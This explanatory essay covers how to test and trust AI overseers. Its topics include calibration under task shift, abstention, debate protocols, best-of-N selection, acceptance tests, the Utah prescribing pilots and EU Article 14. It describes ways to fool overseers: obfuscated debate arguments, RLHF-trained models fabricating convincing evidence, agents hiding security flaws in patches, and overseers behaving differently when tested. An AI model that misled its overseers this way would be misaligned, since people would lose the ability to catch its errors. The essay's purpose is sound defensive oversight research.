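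Current models make many confident errors. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examines agents built on models from six developers, which answered questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Of 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence, 120 (72%) were rated 80 or higher. A provisional rescoring, which counted fewer answers as wrong, reduced that share to about 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost all its answers 90 or higher, so withholding answers rated below 90 would have stopped very few. These models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but if a judge were similarly overconfident, its errors would be just as hard to detect from its stated confidence.

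Confident errors have at least three causes. The overseer's task may change, so its confidence no longer matches its accuracy. An argument may be too complex for the overseer to check. Or somebody may have selected the outputs, or trained the model that produced them, for the overseer's approval, which favours mistakes the overseer doesn't notice.

### When the task changes

Developers often correct a judge's confidence on one task and then use the judge on another. Afrin and Shihab tested this practice in September 2026 with 1,176 transfers, each pairing a judge with an old task and a new one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge in 56 of them, and the rest used open models with at most 9 billion parameters.

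They compared several corrections, including these two, where s is the judge's stated probability that an answer is right:

temperature scaling: g(s) = σ( logit(s) / T )

Platt scaling: g(s) = σ( a · logit(s) + b )

Here logit(s) is log(s/(1 − s)), and σ turns the result back into a probability. Temperature scaling pulls every probability towards 0.5 or pushes it away. Platt scaling can also shift them all up or down, through b. A correction counted as harmful if it made the Brier score on the new task worse than it was with the raw probabilities. In the main 448 transfers, these shares of corrections were harmful:

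| Correction | Fitted on the old task | Fitted on 16 labels from the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Platt scaling | 0.34 | 0.12 |

In the main comparison, temperature scaling with 16 new labels was harmful in 9% of transfers, while Platt scaling fitted on the old task was harmful in 34%. Most of that difference comes from the choice of correction, since temperature scaling fitted on the old task was harmful in only 13%. New labels made a much bigger difference to Platt scaling. The estimates are rough, with a 95% interval of 0% to 24% around the 9%.

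Correcting a judge's confidence scores can be harmless and still leave it a poor judge. Temperature scaling with 16 new labels lowered the judges' average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243, barely better than the 0.25 earned by a constant confidence of 0.5. The scaling mostly lowered near-certain confidence scores. The AUROC stayed at 0.611, so the scores distinguished the judges' errors from their correct answers no better than before.

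Afrin and Shihab also prove that unlabelled cases from the new task can't guarantee calibration by themselves. Suppose every new case looks the same to the judge and gets the same score, and either a quarter or three quarters of the answers are right. Without labels, a developer sees the same data either way, so any method must give the same probability in both situations. Because the true rates are 0.5 apart, that probability is off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

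A change in accuracy isn't a reliable warning either. Suppose a judge gives half its answers a probability of 0.25 and half 0.75, and is perfectly calibrated. On a new task, the answers it rates at 0.25 are right 75% of the time, and those it rates at 0.75 are right 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% on both tasks, but every probability is off by 0.5 on the new one. In the experiments, the change in accuracy had a correlation of 0.25 with the damage done by Platt scaling, and 0.09 when a second model wrote the answers, but neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

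Sixteen labels are enough to improve a correction but not to certify that it is safe. Afrin and Shihab built a statistical test that can prove a correction has failed. Even with 1,024 labels from each task, it detected only 13% of the failures, so passing the test is not evidence that a correction works.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar cases

The impossibility proof covers any change between the old task and the new one, including a change in which answers are right. A developer can do more by assuming that a given case would have the same label on both tasks. If the old task also includes cases like the new ones, giving those cases extra weight then produces the right correction. Afrin and Shihab's data had almost no such overlap. A simple classifier could typically tell old text from new text perfectly, and weighting the old cases made no difference.

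The overseer can abstain on new cases that don't resemble any old ones. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a four-step algorithm for abstaining and works out what it can guarantee when the new cases are arbitrary, even if an adversary who knows the classifier chose them.

1. Fit a rule to labelled cases from the old task.
2. Collect a batch of unlabelled new cases.
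3. Look for another rule from the same family that agrees with the fitted rule on the old cases but disagrees with it on many of the new ones.
4. Abstain wherever the two rules disagree, and repeat until no such rule remains.

Like El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy, the algorithm abstains where rules that fit the old labels disagree, but only if the disagreement covers many new cases, so it can keep answering ordinary ones. With high probability, it guarantees that

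(share of new cases accepted and wrong) + (share of ordinary cases rejected) ≤ ε

where ε shrinks roughly as √(d/n). The number d measures how complex the family of rules is, and n is the number of labelled cases, with an equally large batch of new ones.

The batch is necessary because an adversary can find one case that the classifier gets wrong and submit it a thousand times. Each copy looks ordinary, and only the repetition is suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this by repeating handwritten letters that a classifier misread. A version of their algorithm rejected mostly the repeated letters, while methods that choose where to abstain without looking at the new cases fail on this attack. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), a follow-up, describes the need for unlabelled examples as proved.

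The guarantee assumes that the right label for a case never changes and that the correct rule belongs to a known family of limited complexity. If the best rule in the family is wrong on a small share η of cases, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below roughly √η. If η is 1%, for example, the lowest rate a method could guarantee is about 10%. Nobody knows such a family for deciding whether a research proof is sound or a code change is safe, so the theorem doesn't give a usable error rate for an AI judge.

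It also sets no fixed limit on how many of the new cases the overseer can abstain on. If they have nothing in common with the old ones, the overseer may have to abstain on them all. On Afrin and Shihab's tasks, a rule that abstained on unfamiliar text would have abstained on nearly everything until somebody labelled some of it. Abstaining this way is sensible on a new task, but it doesn't help with a wrong answer that looks like ordinary work.

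### Arguments too complex to check

In a debate about a hard question, one AI system can break its argument into steps and the other can attack the weakest, so the judge has to settle only that step. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a way to defeat this method, found in experiments with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere.

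One illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, in two steps: there are none below some number X, and none above it. At least one step is false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so failing to find a factor proves little. They were more worried about their physics questions, because they believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every one they had been studying and saw no easy way to tell these from honest arguments. To construct one, the dishonest debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be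 true if it is wrong, argues from it, and repeats. If the answer is wrong, many of these plausible claims will be false, but nobody will know which ones.

Suppose a judge thinks that a 200-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one flaw. The judge checks ten random steps and finds them all correct. An argument with one flaw would pass this check 95% of the time, so the judge's confidence should rise only from 50% to 51%. To be 95% confident, the judge would have to check 190 steps and find them all correct. A judge who treats ten correct steps as strong evidence will be confidently wrong about half the time. Similarly, a judge who is 99% sure of each of 200 independent steps should be only 13% sure that all of them are correct.

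An honest judge could use this arithmetic to recognise such a case and abstain. The warning signs are that one bad step would ruin the argument, that there are too many steps to check, and that the opponent insists there is a flaw but can't point to it. But a sound argument looks the same when a dishonest opponent attacks it. The judge would have to abstain on both, which prevents the confident error but loses the sound argument. That loss could be large. Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions have no supporting argument small or robust enough to verify this way.

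### What prover–estimator debate offers

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw.

1. The prover gives an answer and splits the argument for it into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
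4. The debate moves to that subclaim, which the prover splits in turn.
5. In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to check.

Leaving out a scaling factor, the prover's reward in each round is

reward = direction · (outcome − estimator's probability)

where direction is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither player knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, the subclaim is true nine times in ten, for a gain of 0.1, and false one time in ten, for a loss of 0.9. The average gain is zero. The estimator can therefore defeat an obfuscated argument with well-calibrated doubt, without finding the flaw.

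An honest prover can also win if it can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is stable. An argument is stable if changing each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. If two thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to hold has a ρ of 10, because ten separate 1% doubts can add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion.

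The honest prover's guaranteed average payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the debate. With three levels, the payoff is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. Arguments that depend on every step therefore give a very weak training signal. The estimator's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so each round can have only a few of them. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in how the original theorem defined stability.

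If the prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects the argument even when its conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these rejections because their protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. A developer should therefore record such a rejection as "not established" rather than "false", which makes the rejection closer to an abstention than to a verdict.

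The theorem also describes averages over many questions. A low average payoff for the prover can be a sign that training has failed, but a developer can't tell from it which answers are wrong. The guarantee assumes that training brings both players close to their best strategies and that the human judgments in the last round are right.

### When selection favours convincing mistakes

Developers often generate several outputs and keep the one the overseer likes best. Suppose that 45% of a model's outputs on some problem are right, 50% are plainly wrong and 5% are wrong but convincing. The overseer approves the right ones with 95% confidence and the convincing mistakes with 99%, and it rejects the rest. If the developer keeps the output with the strongest approval, the results are:

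| Outputs generated | Chosen output is right | Chosen output is wrong but convincing | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 5% | 90% |
| 4 | 75% | 19% | 80% |
| 16 | 44% | 56% | 44% |
| 64 | 4% | 96% | 4% |

Choosing among four outputs helps, because most single outputs are plainly wrong. But among 16, there is likely to be a convincing mistake, and the overseer rates it above every right answer. A stricter confidence threshold makes things worse, since a threshold of 98% would let through only the convincing mistakes. A calibration test on single outputs would show little of this problem, because the overseer's approvals have an average confidence of about 95% and 90% of them are right.

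The damage depends on how the overseer ranks the outputs. If the two confidences were swapped, so that right answers got 99%, choosing among four outputs would reduce convincing mistakes from 5% to 3%. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the similar example of a judge whose scores are all too high by the same amount. The judge still ranks the outputs correctly, so choosing its top-scored output does no harm. Selection also preserves calibration if the outputs are independent and the overseer's confidence on each problem is exactly right at every level. But people are often overconfident near certainty, and selection makes verdicts in that range more common.

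*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, under mild conditions, that stronger selection of this kind always helps, always hurts, or has a single turning point. In the example, the turning point comes after only a few outputs. A developer needs labelled outputs to find it, because the overseer's approval keeps rising past that point.

Random scoring errors can also make the chosen output look better than it is. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this when a system tests K changes to itself and keeps the one with the best score. On fresh test cases,

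average overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ

where h² is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences, σ is the spread of the scores, and κ is how far the best of K scores lies above the average, in units of σ. If half the variation is noise, the spread is 10 points and the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 4 looks about 5 points too good and the best of 16 about 9.

A judge that does well overall can still be poor at picking the best of several replies. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four replies each. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels, but choosing its favourite captured only 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, and the correlation among replies to the same prompt was only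 0.27. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) also found that judges were less accurate when picking the one sound output from a group with several flawed ones than when comparing a single pair. Developers who use a judge for selection should therefore test it on groups of outputs for the same prompt.

### When training favours convincing mistakes

Training can do more damage than selection because it changes the model's outputs. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models against automatic checkers with consistent faults. One checker accepted wrong numerical answers within an interval around the right one. As training went on, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100%. A checker's error rate at the start of training is therefore a poor predictor of its error rate later.

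*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether people have the same problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of, usually with an automatic stand-in for the people. The experiment used two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long stories and one to solve programming problems. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program.

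| Task | Rise in human approval, in points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. The trained story model made up more convincing evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators approved more wrong story answers with 100% confidence, while the increase for wrong programs was mostly at 75% confidence.

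The confidence figures are weak evidence, however. For programs, a fully confident verdict paid $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, while "unsure" paid $2. Someone guessing at random would average $5 by claiming certainty, so the payments discouraged the abstentions that might have exposed the problem. For stories, payment didn't depend on the stated confidence.

Later work casts doubt on the main result too. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, presented in 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the automatic judge of the story answers never saw the stories. The model saw such short extracts that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. With the full stories, a newer model and some other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. Chandna and colleagues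 reran only the version with the general reward and didn't repeat the human study.

The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, in which the model and the judge can usually see the relevant material. It still shows what can happen when both lack it, because a model that can't find the right answer can earn approval only by sounding right. Neither experiment tests the most important case for oversight, in which the model knows the answer and the judge can't check it.

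A model's mistakes can also become more convincing as the model improves, even if it isn't trained against the judge. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that AI judges were much worse at rejecting wrong answers from stronger models than from weaker ones. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, while stronger ones consistently carried an early mistake through the rest of the solution.

Repeating a check with the same judge may not help. Suppose a judge checks 100 wrong outputs five times each. It accepts ten of them every time and has a 50% chance of accepting each of the other 90 on any given check. About three of the 90 will pass all five checks, as will the ten, which further checks would never remove. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses such blind spots and concludes that developers must test a judge on mistakes made by the model it will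 oversee. A judge that is excellent at spotting random or artificial errors can still miss the ones this model tends to make.

### Fresh labels on confident verdicts

To find confident errors, a team has to keep rechecking random samples of accepted verdicts, as in the earlier example with 100 confident human verdicts. If the developer selects among outputs, the team should sample from the selected ones.

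The number of checks needed depends on how low the error rate must be. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies systems that combine a cheap check with an expensive, trusted one. It measures how often these systems accept wrong answers, reject right ones and use the expensive check. Keeping both kinds of error rare may require using the expensive check often, depending on the quality of the cheap one.

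New labels are useful only if the labeler can find the errors. A second reviewer with the same ten minutes may be fooled by the same program, and Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check outputs can be misled too. Running hidden tests, consulting the original source or waiting for the real outcome provides evidence that doesn't depend on how well the output's author argues. An obfuscated argument may have no such check, and experts can't label it reliably.

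### Adjusting caution as failures appear

Instead of fixing a threshold in advance, an overseer can become more cautious after each failure. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, developed a method of this kind for AI agents in May 2026. The agent proposes several actions, one of which is a safe default, such as doing nothing. Several overseers score each action, and the system picks the one with the highest value of

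usefulness − λ · concern

Concern is the total difference between the overseers' scores for the action and their scores for the default. The level of caution, λ, changes after every action:

new λ = λ + η · (loss − α)

Here α is the target failure rate, η sets the size of the adjustments, and the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, a failure raises λ by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 safe actions to undo the effect of one failure.

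The average loss over the first t actions is at most

α + ( (λ* − λ₀)/η + 1 ) / t

where λ₀ is the starting level of caution and λ* is a level at which the system always chooses the default. If λ* − λ₀ is 3 and η is 0.3, the failure rate can exceed the target by up to 10 percentage points over 110 actions and by 1 point over 1,100. This holds even if the tasks change or an adversary chooses them, so the method doesn't need the new cases to resemble the old ones.

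Overman and Bayati tested it on 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each problem. Half the time, the researchers told the agent to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 overseers scored each patch after seeing four random files from the project.

| Policy | Patches chosen with a hidden flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
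| Always choose the safe default | 0% | 12.0% |
| 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% target | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always choose the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The failure rates were close to their targets, but the overseers contributed little. A system that ignored them and used the most thorough patch on a random 9% of problems and the default on the rest would also choose a flawed patch about 5% of the time. It would solve about 13.5% of problems, compared with 14.3% for the method. The controller can meet its target with poor overseers by choosing the default more often.

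The guarantee depends on detecting failures. In the experiment, the researchers knew which patches had flaws because they had requested the flaws. The method tolerates random errors and limited delays in the reported losses, but not failures that are systematically missed. If checks find only half the failures, the true rate is 10% when the observed rate is held at 5%. If they find none, every confident error counts as a success and makes the system less cautious.

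The method also needs a default action that never causes a loss, and at least one overseer must score every other action differently from that default. If all the overseers score a harmful action the same as doing nothing, its concern is zero and no level of caution will block it. Overman and Bayati add that controlling a long-run failure rate is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The controller learns from failures, so if an action deleted the only copy of a database, the controller would become more cautious only after the data was gone.

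## Writing and maintaining the acceptance test

A controller that learns from failures can't prevent the first one, so the developer needs an acceptance test before relying on an overseer. The developer writes down what the overseer must achieve, runs the overseer on labelled cases, and relies on its verdicts only if it passes. The developer has to finalize the requirements before anyone sees the results, because it is easy to excuse a narrow failure afterwards.

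### What the test has to name

Without any one of these seven items, a poor overseer could pass.

| Item | How a poor overseer could pass without it |
|---|---|
| Cases covered | The developer pads the test with easy cases |
| Source of reference labels | The labels come from a model that makes the same mistakes |
| Highest selective risk | The overseer guesses whenever it is unsure |
| Lowest coverage | The overseer abstains on nearly everything |
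| Accuracy of the most confident verdicts | Good verdicts elsewhere make up for confident errors |
| Fallback | Cases without a verdict go through as if approved |
| Escalation capacity | The overseer abstains on more cases than people can review |

Padding the test with easy cases is the hardest of these to notice from outside. If an overseer is wrong on 20 of 100 difficult code changes, adding 900 spelling corrections that it judges correctly lowers its error rate from 20% to 2%. *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports that the Jev judge was right on 99.8% of the items that all 13 other language-model judges got right, but on only 81.3% of the JudgeBench test pairs. The written test should therefore specify how the developer draws the cases, preferably at random from a stated period of real work, and how many there are of each type.

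The test also needs a rule for unusable outputs. If the developer drops every case on which the overseer crashes or returns a garbled reply, the test may lose its hard cases. Carnegie Mellon's Jev study counted such outputs as errors and never reran a judge to get a better answer. It also kept its test cases separate from those used to set thresholds, so that no source question appeared in both sets.

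A test that requires only a low expected calibration error (ECE) would pass the constant judge from earlier, which always reports 0.82 and can't rank its errors. This judge fails if the developer applies limits on selective risk and coverage at the same threshold, because it can meet a 5% limit on risk only by abstaining on every case. A separate minimum for error ranking (AUROC) is therefore unnecessary, though AUROC can help explain why a judge failed.

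### How many verdicts the test needs

The binomial bound used to set a threshold also determines the size of the test. If n accepted verdicts contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate, R, satisfies

(1 − R)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives R = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 verdicts and no errors, the bound is 0.99%. Getting it down to 0.1% takes 2,995 verdicts without an error. Each error found raises the number required:

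| Errors found | Verdicts needed for a 1% bound | Verdicts needed for a 0.1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |

These numbers refer to accepted verdicts only. An overseer with 60% coverage needs about 500 cases to produce 300 accepted verdicts. The verdicts should also be independent, so 300 variations on ten code changes provide much less evidence than 300 different changes.

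The smallest possible test often fails good overseers. An overseer with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would complete 300 verdicts without an error only 22% of the time. A test with 1,049 verdicts can allow five errors and still keep the bound at 1%, and the same overseer would pass it 57% of the time. A developer who expects the overseer to be only slightly better than the limit should use the larger test.

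Labelling is often the main expense. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) had people score conversations between customers and AI voice agents. Scoring each one took 24 to 36 minutes, so an annotator finished 10 to 15 in a six-hour day. At that speed, one person needs 20 to 30 days to produce 300 labels and 200 to 300 days to produce 3,000. Few teams will be able to demonstrate a 0.1% error rate for work that takes half an hour to check. Doing so costs less when running a program or looking up a record settles the answer.

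### Seeded cases and blind audits

Most ordinary cases have an answer that a capable judge could find, so they don't show whether an overseer abstains for good reasons. The developer can add cases where abstaining is the right response. For a code reviewer, these might include a change that calls a function whose source is missing, a change with two contradictory specifications, or a change whose safety depends on an undocumented outside service.

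Each seeded case should have a second version with the missing piece restored. The overseer earns credit for a pair only if it abstains on the incomplete version and judges the complete one correctly. *AgentAbstain* scores agents the same way. Results on seeded cases belong in a separate row from coverage and selective risk, since the developer decides how many seeded cases to include.

An overseer may also need to abstain because a case exceeds its ability, which is harder to stage than missing information. To test this, the developer can use past mistakes, such as changes that passed review and later caused an outage. The overseer passes if it rejects the change or abstains, and fails if it approves the change.

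An AI overseer may also recognise a test and behave more carefully during it. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, raised a similar concern about alignment tests in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. A developer can reduce the risk by building seeded cases from real work, scattering them through normal traffic and replacing them regularly. If another model can tell the seeded cases from ordinary ones, the overseer may be able to as well.

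Once the overseer is in use, blind audits check its verdicts. Each day, the system picks a few accepted verdicts at random and adds those cases to the human review queue, where they look the same as escalated ones. The reviewer doesn't see the overseer's verdict or confidence, so they can't simply agree with it. Ten audits a day produce 300 in six working weeks.

Auditors also miss flaws, and planting known flaws is a way to estimate how often. If auditors find 24 of 30 planted flaws, they detect about 80%. An audit that finds errors in 2% of verdicts then suggests a true error rate of about 2.5%, and an audit that finds none in 300 verdicts puts the upper bound at about 1.25% instead of 1%. These estimates assume that real flaws are no harder to find than planted ones.

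### A test for a code-review overseer

At a fictional company, AI agents write 200 code changes a day. An AI overseer approves each change, rejects it or abstains. The company wants evidence before it lets approved changes go live without anyone reading them. Its engineers can review 90 changes a day. They reserve 10 of those reviews for audits, leaving 80 for escalation, so the overseer must cover at least 60% of the changes.

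| Item | Requirement | First result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases covered | 1,000 changes of up to 400 lines, drawn at random from the past two months | Drawn as required | Pass |
| Reference labels | Hidden tests and two senior engineers working separately, with a third to settle disputes | All but 2 of the 700 judged changes settled | Pass |
| Highest selective risk | 95% upper bound of at most 5% | 22 wrong of 698, bound 4.5% | Pass |
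| Lowest coverage | 60% | 70% | Pass |
| Verdicts with at least 99% confidence | 95% upper bound on errors of at most 2% | 14 wrong of 400, bound 5.4% | **Fail** |
| Seeded pairs | Both versions handled correctly in at least 40 of 60 | 44 | Pass |
| Fallback | An unreviewed change never goes live | None of 25 changes left in the queue went live | Pass |
| Escalation capacity | At most 80 changes on the busiest day | 71 | Pass |

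The overseer fails the test because it made 14 errors in those 400 verdicts, when being at least 99% sure of them implies about four at most. Its other accepted verdicts were slightly more accurate, with 8 errors in 298, so its highest confidence rating does not indicate extra reliability.

However, its abstentions were sensible. The engineers also labelled 100 of the 300 changes on which it abstained, and its withheld verdicts were wrong on 33. They needed only a sample of these changes because withheld verdicts don't affect selective risk.

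Of the 14 confident errors, 11 were approvals of changes to access permissions. The company decides to send every permission change to an engineer rather than look for a better overseer. It tests this fix on 1,000 new changes, because it chose the fix after seeing the errors in the first 1,000. With permission changes counted as abstentions, the overseer gives verdicts on 65% of the new changes and gets 15 of those 650 wrong, so the upper bound on its error rate is 3.5%. Of the 360 verdicts with at least 99% confidence, 2 are wrong, and the upper bound is 1.7%. The engineers now receive about 70 escalated changes a day, still within their limit, and the other requirements hold. The overseer passes, but only for changes that don't affect permissions.

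The company should also limit the number of attempts. An overseer whose true error rate is exactly at the limit has up to a 5% chance of passing that requirement by luck. Over five attempts on fresh cases, the chance rises to about 23%.

### When experts disagree or nobody knows

The engineers couldn't settle two of the 700 judged changes. Counting both as errors raises the upper bound from 4.5% to 4.8%, so the overseer would pass that requirement either way. If a result depends on how the developer counts the disputed cases, the test hasn't established that the overseer is good enough.

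Disagreement can be much more common than that. Singh and colleagues had three trained annotators score 242 conversations on a dozen measures, and a fourth, more senior annotator ruled on the conversations where they differed most. The gap between the highest and lowest annotator averaged 11% of their mean score for accuracy on critical details such as account numbers, and 77% for whether the agent achieved the customer's goal despite speech-recognition errors. In one set of telecom conversations, one annotator counted an average of 1.3 turns for the agent to recover from an error, and another counted 4.9. An AI judge's measured performance could therefore vary widely depending on which annotator supplied the labels.

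An AI judge's scores can differ from human scores even when the human annotators largely agree. On two safety measures, the annotators were fairly close to one another, but in the telecom conversations their scores were three to six times as high as those from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Vague labels can't explain that gap. Either the judges are wrong or they are applying the scoring instructions differently, and either problem needs to be corrected before anyone uses their scores.

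When people disagree because a question has more than one reasonable answer, the test can accept any of those answers or require the overseer to predict how the experts would split. When nobody knows who produced the labels, the result should be called agreement, not accuracy, as *JEV-as-a-Judge* does for one of its collections. Rechecking only the labels that the judge disputes saves work, but it inflates the judge's score because corrections can only turn its errors into right answers. A random sample of undisputed labels should therefore be rechecked too.

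If no expert can answer the question, one substitute is to wait for the outcome. For example, a company can record whether an approved change caused a failure or had to be reversed within 90 days. But outcomes exist only for changes that went live, so they can't show whether the overseer was right to reject the others. They can also fail to reveal a flaw for years, such as a security hole that nobody has attacked.

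The other substitute is a check that a persuasive output can't influence, such as a hidden test or an independent repetition of an experiment. Questions that experts have since settled also work if the overseer can't look up the answers, but they are probably easier than the questions still open. If a class of work has neither outcomes nor such checks, the developer can't score the overseer's verdicts, so the overseer should abstain on the whole class.

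### Reducing human review in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from the startup Nolla Health prescribes topical acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* instead reports that the second stage covers about 500 more patients.

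Some cases go to a clinician at every stage. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) lists severe and complex acne among these, and KSL adds cases involving non-topical drugs and patients who don't improve. These rules depend on the type of case or its outcome. None of the three accounts mentions sending a patient to a doctor because the AI is unsure of its recommendation.

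If physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is still 3%, and it falls to 0.6% after 500 prescriptions without an error. That may be enough for mild acne, where a poor choice of cream usually does little harm. But the accounts describe the stages by the number of patients and give no error rate that would delay the next stage. An acceptance test needs such a limit, because with a patient count alone, a system that made ten mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions would still go on to patient 101. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That is enough to measure rare errors, but he didn't say how many errors the company found or who decided what counted as an error.

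An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, shows why a test must define what counts as a case. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes physicians reviewing the first 250 patients before renewal and the next 1,000 after renewal. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. If a class had no errors in 250 renewals, the upper bound on its error rate would be 1.2%. If the 250 patients are spread over all 192 drugs, many drugs may have had one review or none.

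Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Episodic review can be enough if samples are random and errors trigger a return to full review, but it is slow to reveal rare mistakes. Dinsmore reports that reviewers will later sample about 10% of renewals. At that rate, an error that affects one renewal in 1,000 appears in the sample about once in every 10,000 renewals.

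### An evaluator that states its limits

An acceptance test suits an overseer that gives thousands of similar verdicts. An evaluator who judges whether a company's AI models are safe gives too few verdicts for anyone to estimate an error rate, but can still report what each judgement is based on and how sure they are of it.

METR did this in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. They also disclosed that they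 had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, that their review was "relatively lightweight", and that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but had redacted nothing.

Stating the limits makes METR's agreement with Anthropic sound much weaker than a bare statement would, and lets readers see that the agreement depends on the models' limited abilities and would need to be reviewed after each new release.

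An evaluator can also abstain on one question and answer another. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR reported that the model did too well for the tasks to establish a limit, and that METR would need more hard tasks to find one. It still judged, partly from trends in earlier models, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

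Outsiders may be unable to check a judgement even when its limits are stated. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. For a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't repeat the reasoning, and no reference label exists for "the risk was low". METR could build a track record by attaching probabilities to narrower predictions that later events will settle, such as whether a company will report a certain kind of incident within a year. Once the outcomes of a few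 dozen predictions were known, anyone could calculate a Brier score from them.

### What Article 14 requires

European law says more about the powers of human overseers than about their accuracy. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to

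- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two competent people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

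The first requirement in Article 14 concerns the limits of the AI system, not those of the person overseeing it. The article sets no error rate for overseers, no minimum coverage and no test of whether they notice planted mistakes. A reviewer could have every power the article lists, including a stop button, and still approve everything. The article doesn't require an acceptance test, but a company can use one as evidence that its reviewers are effective.

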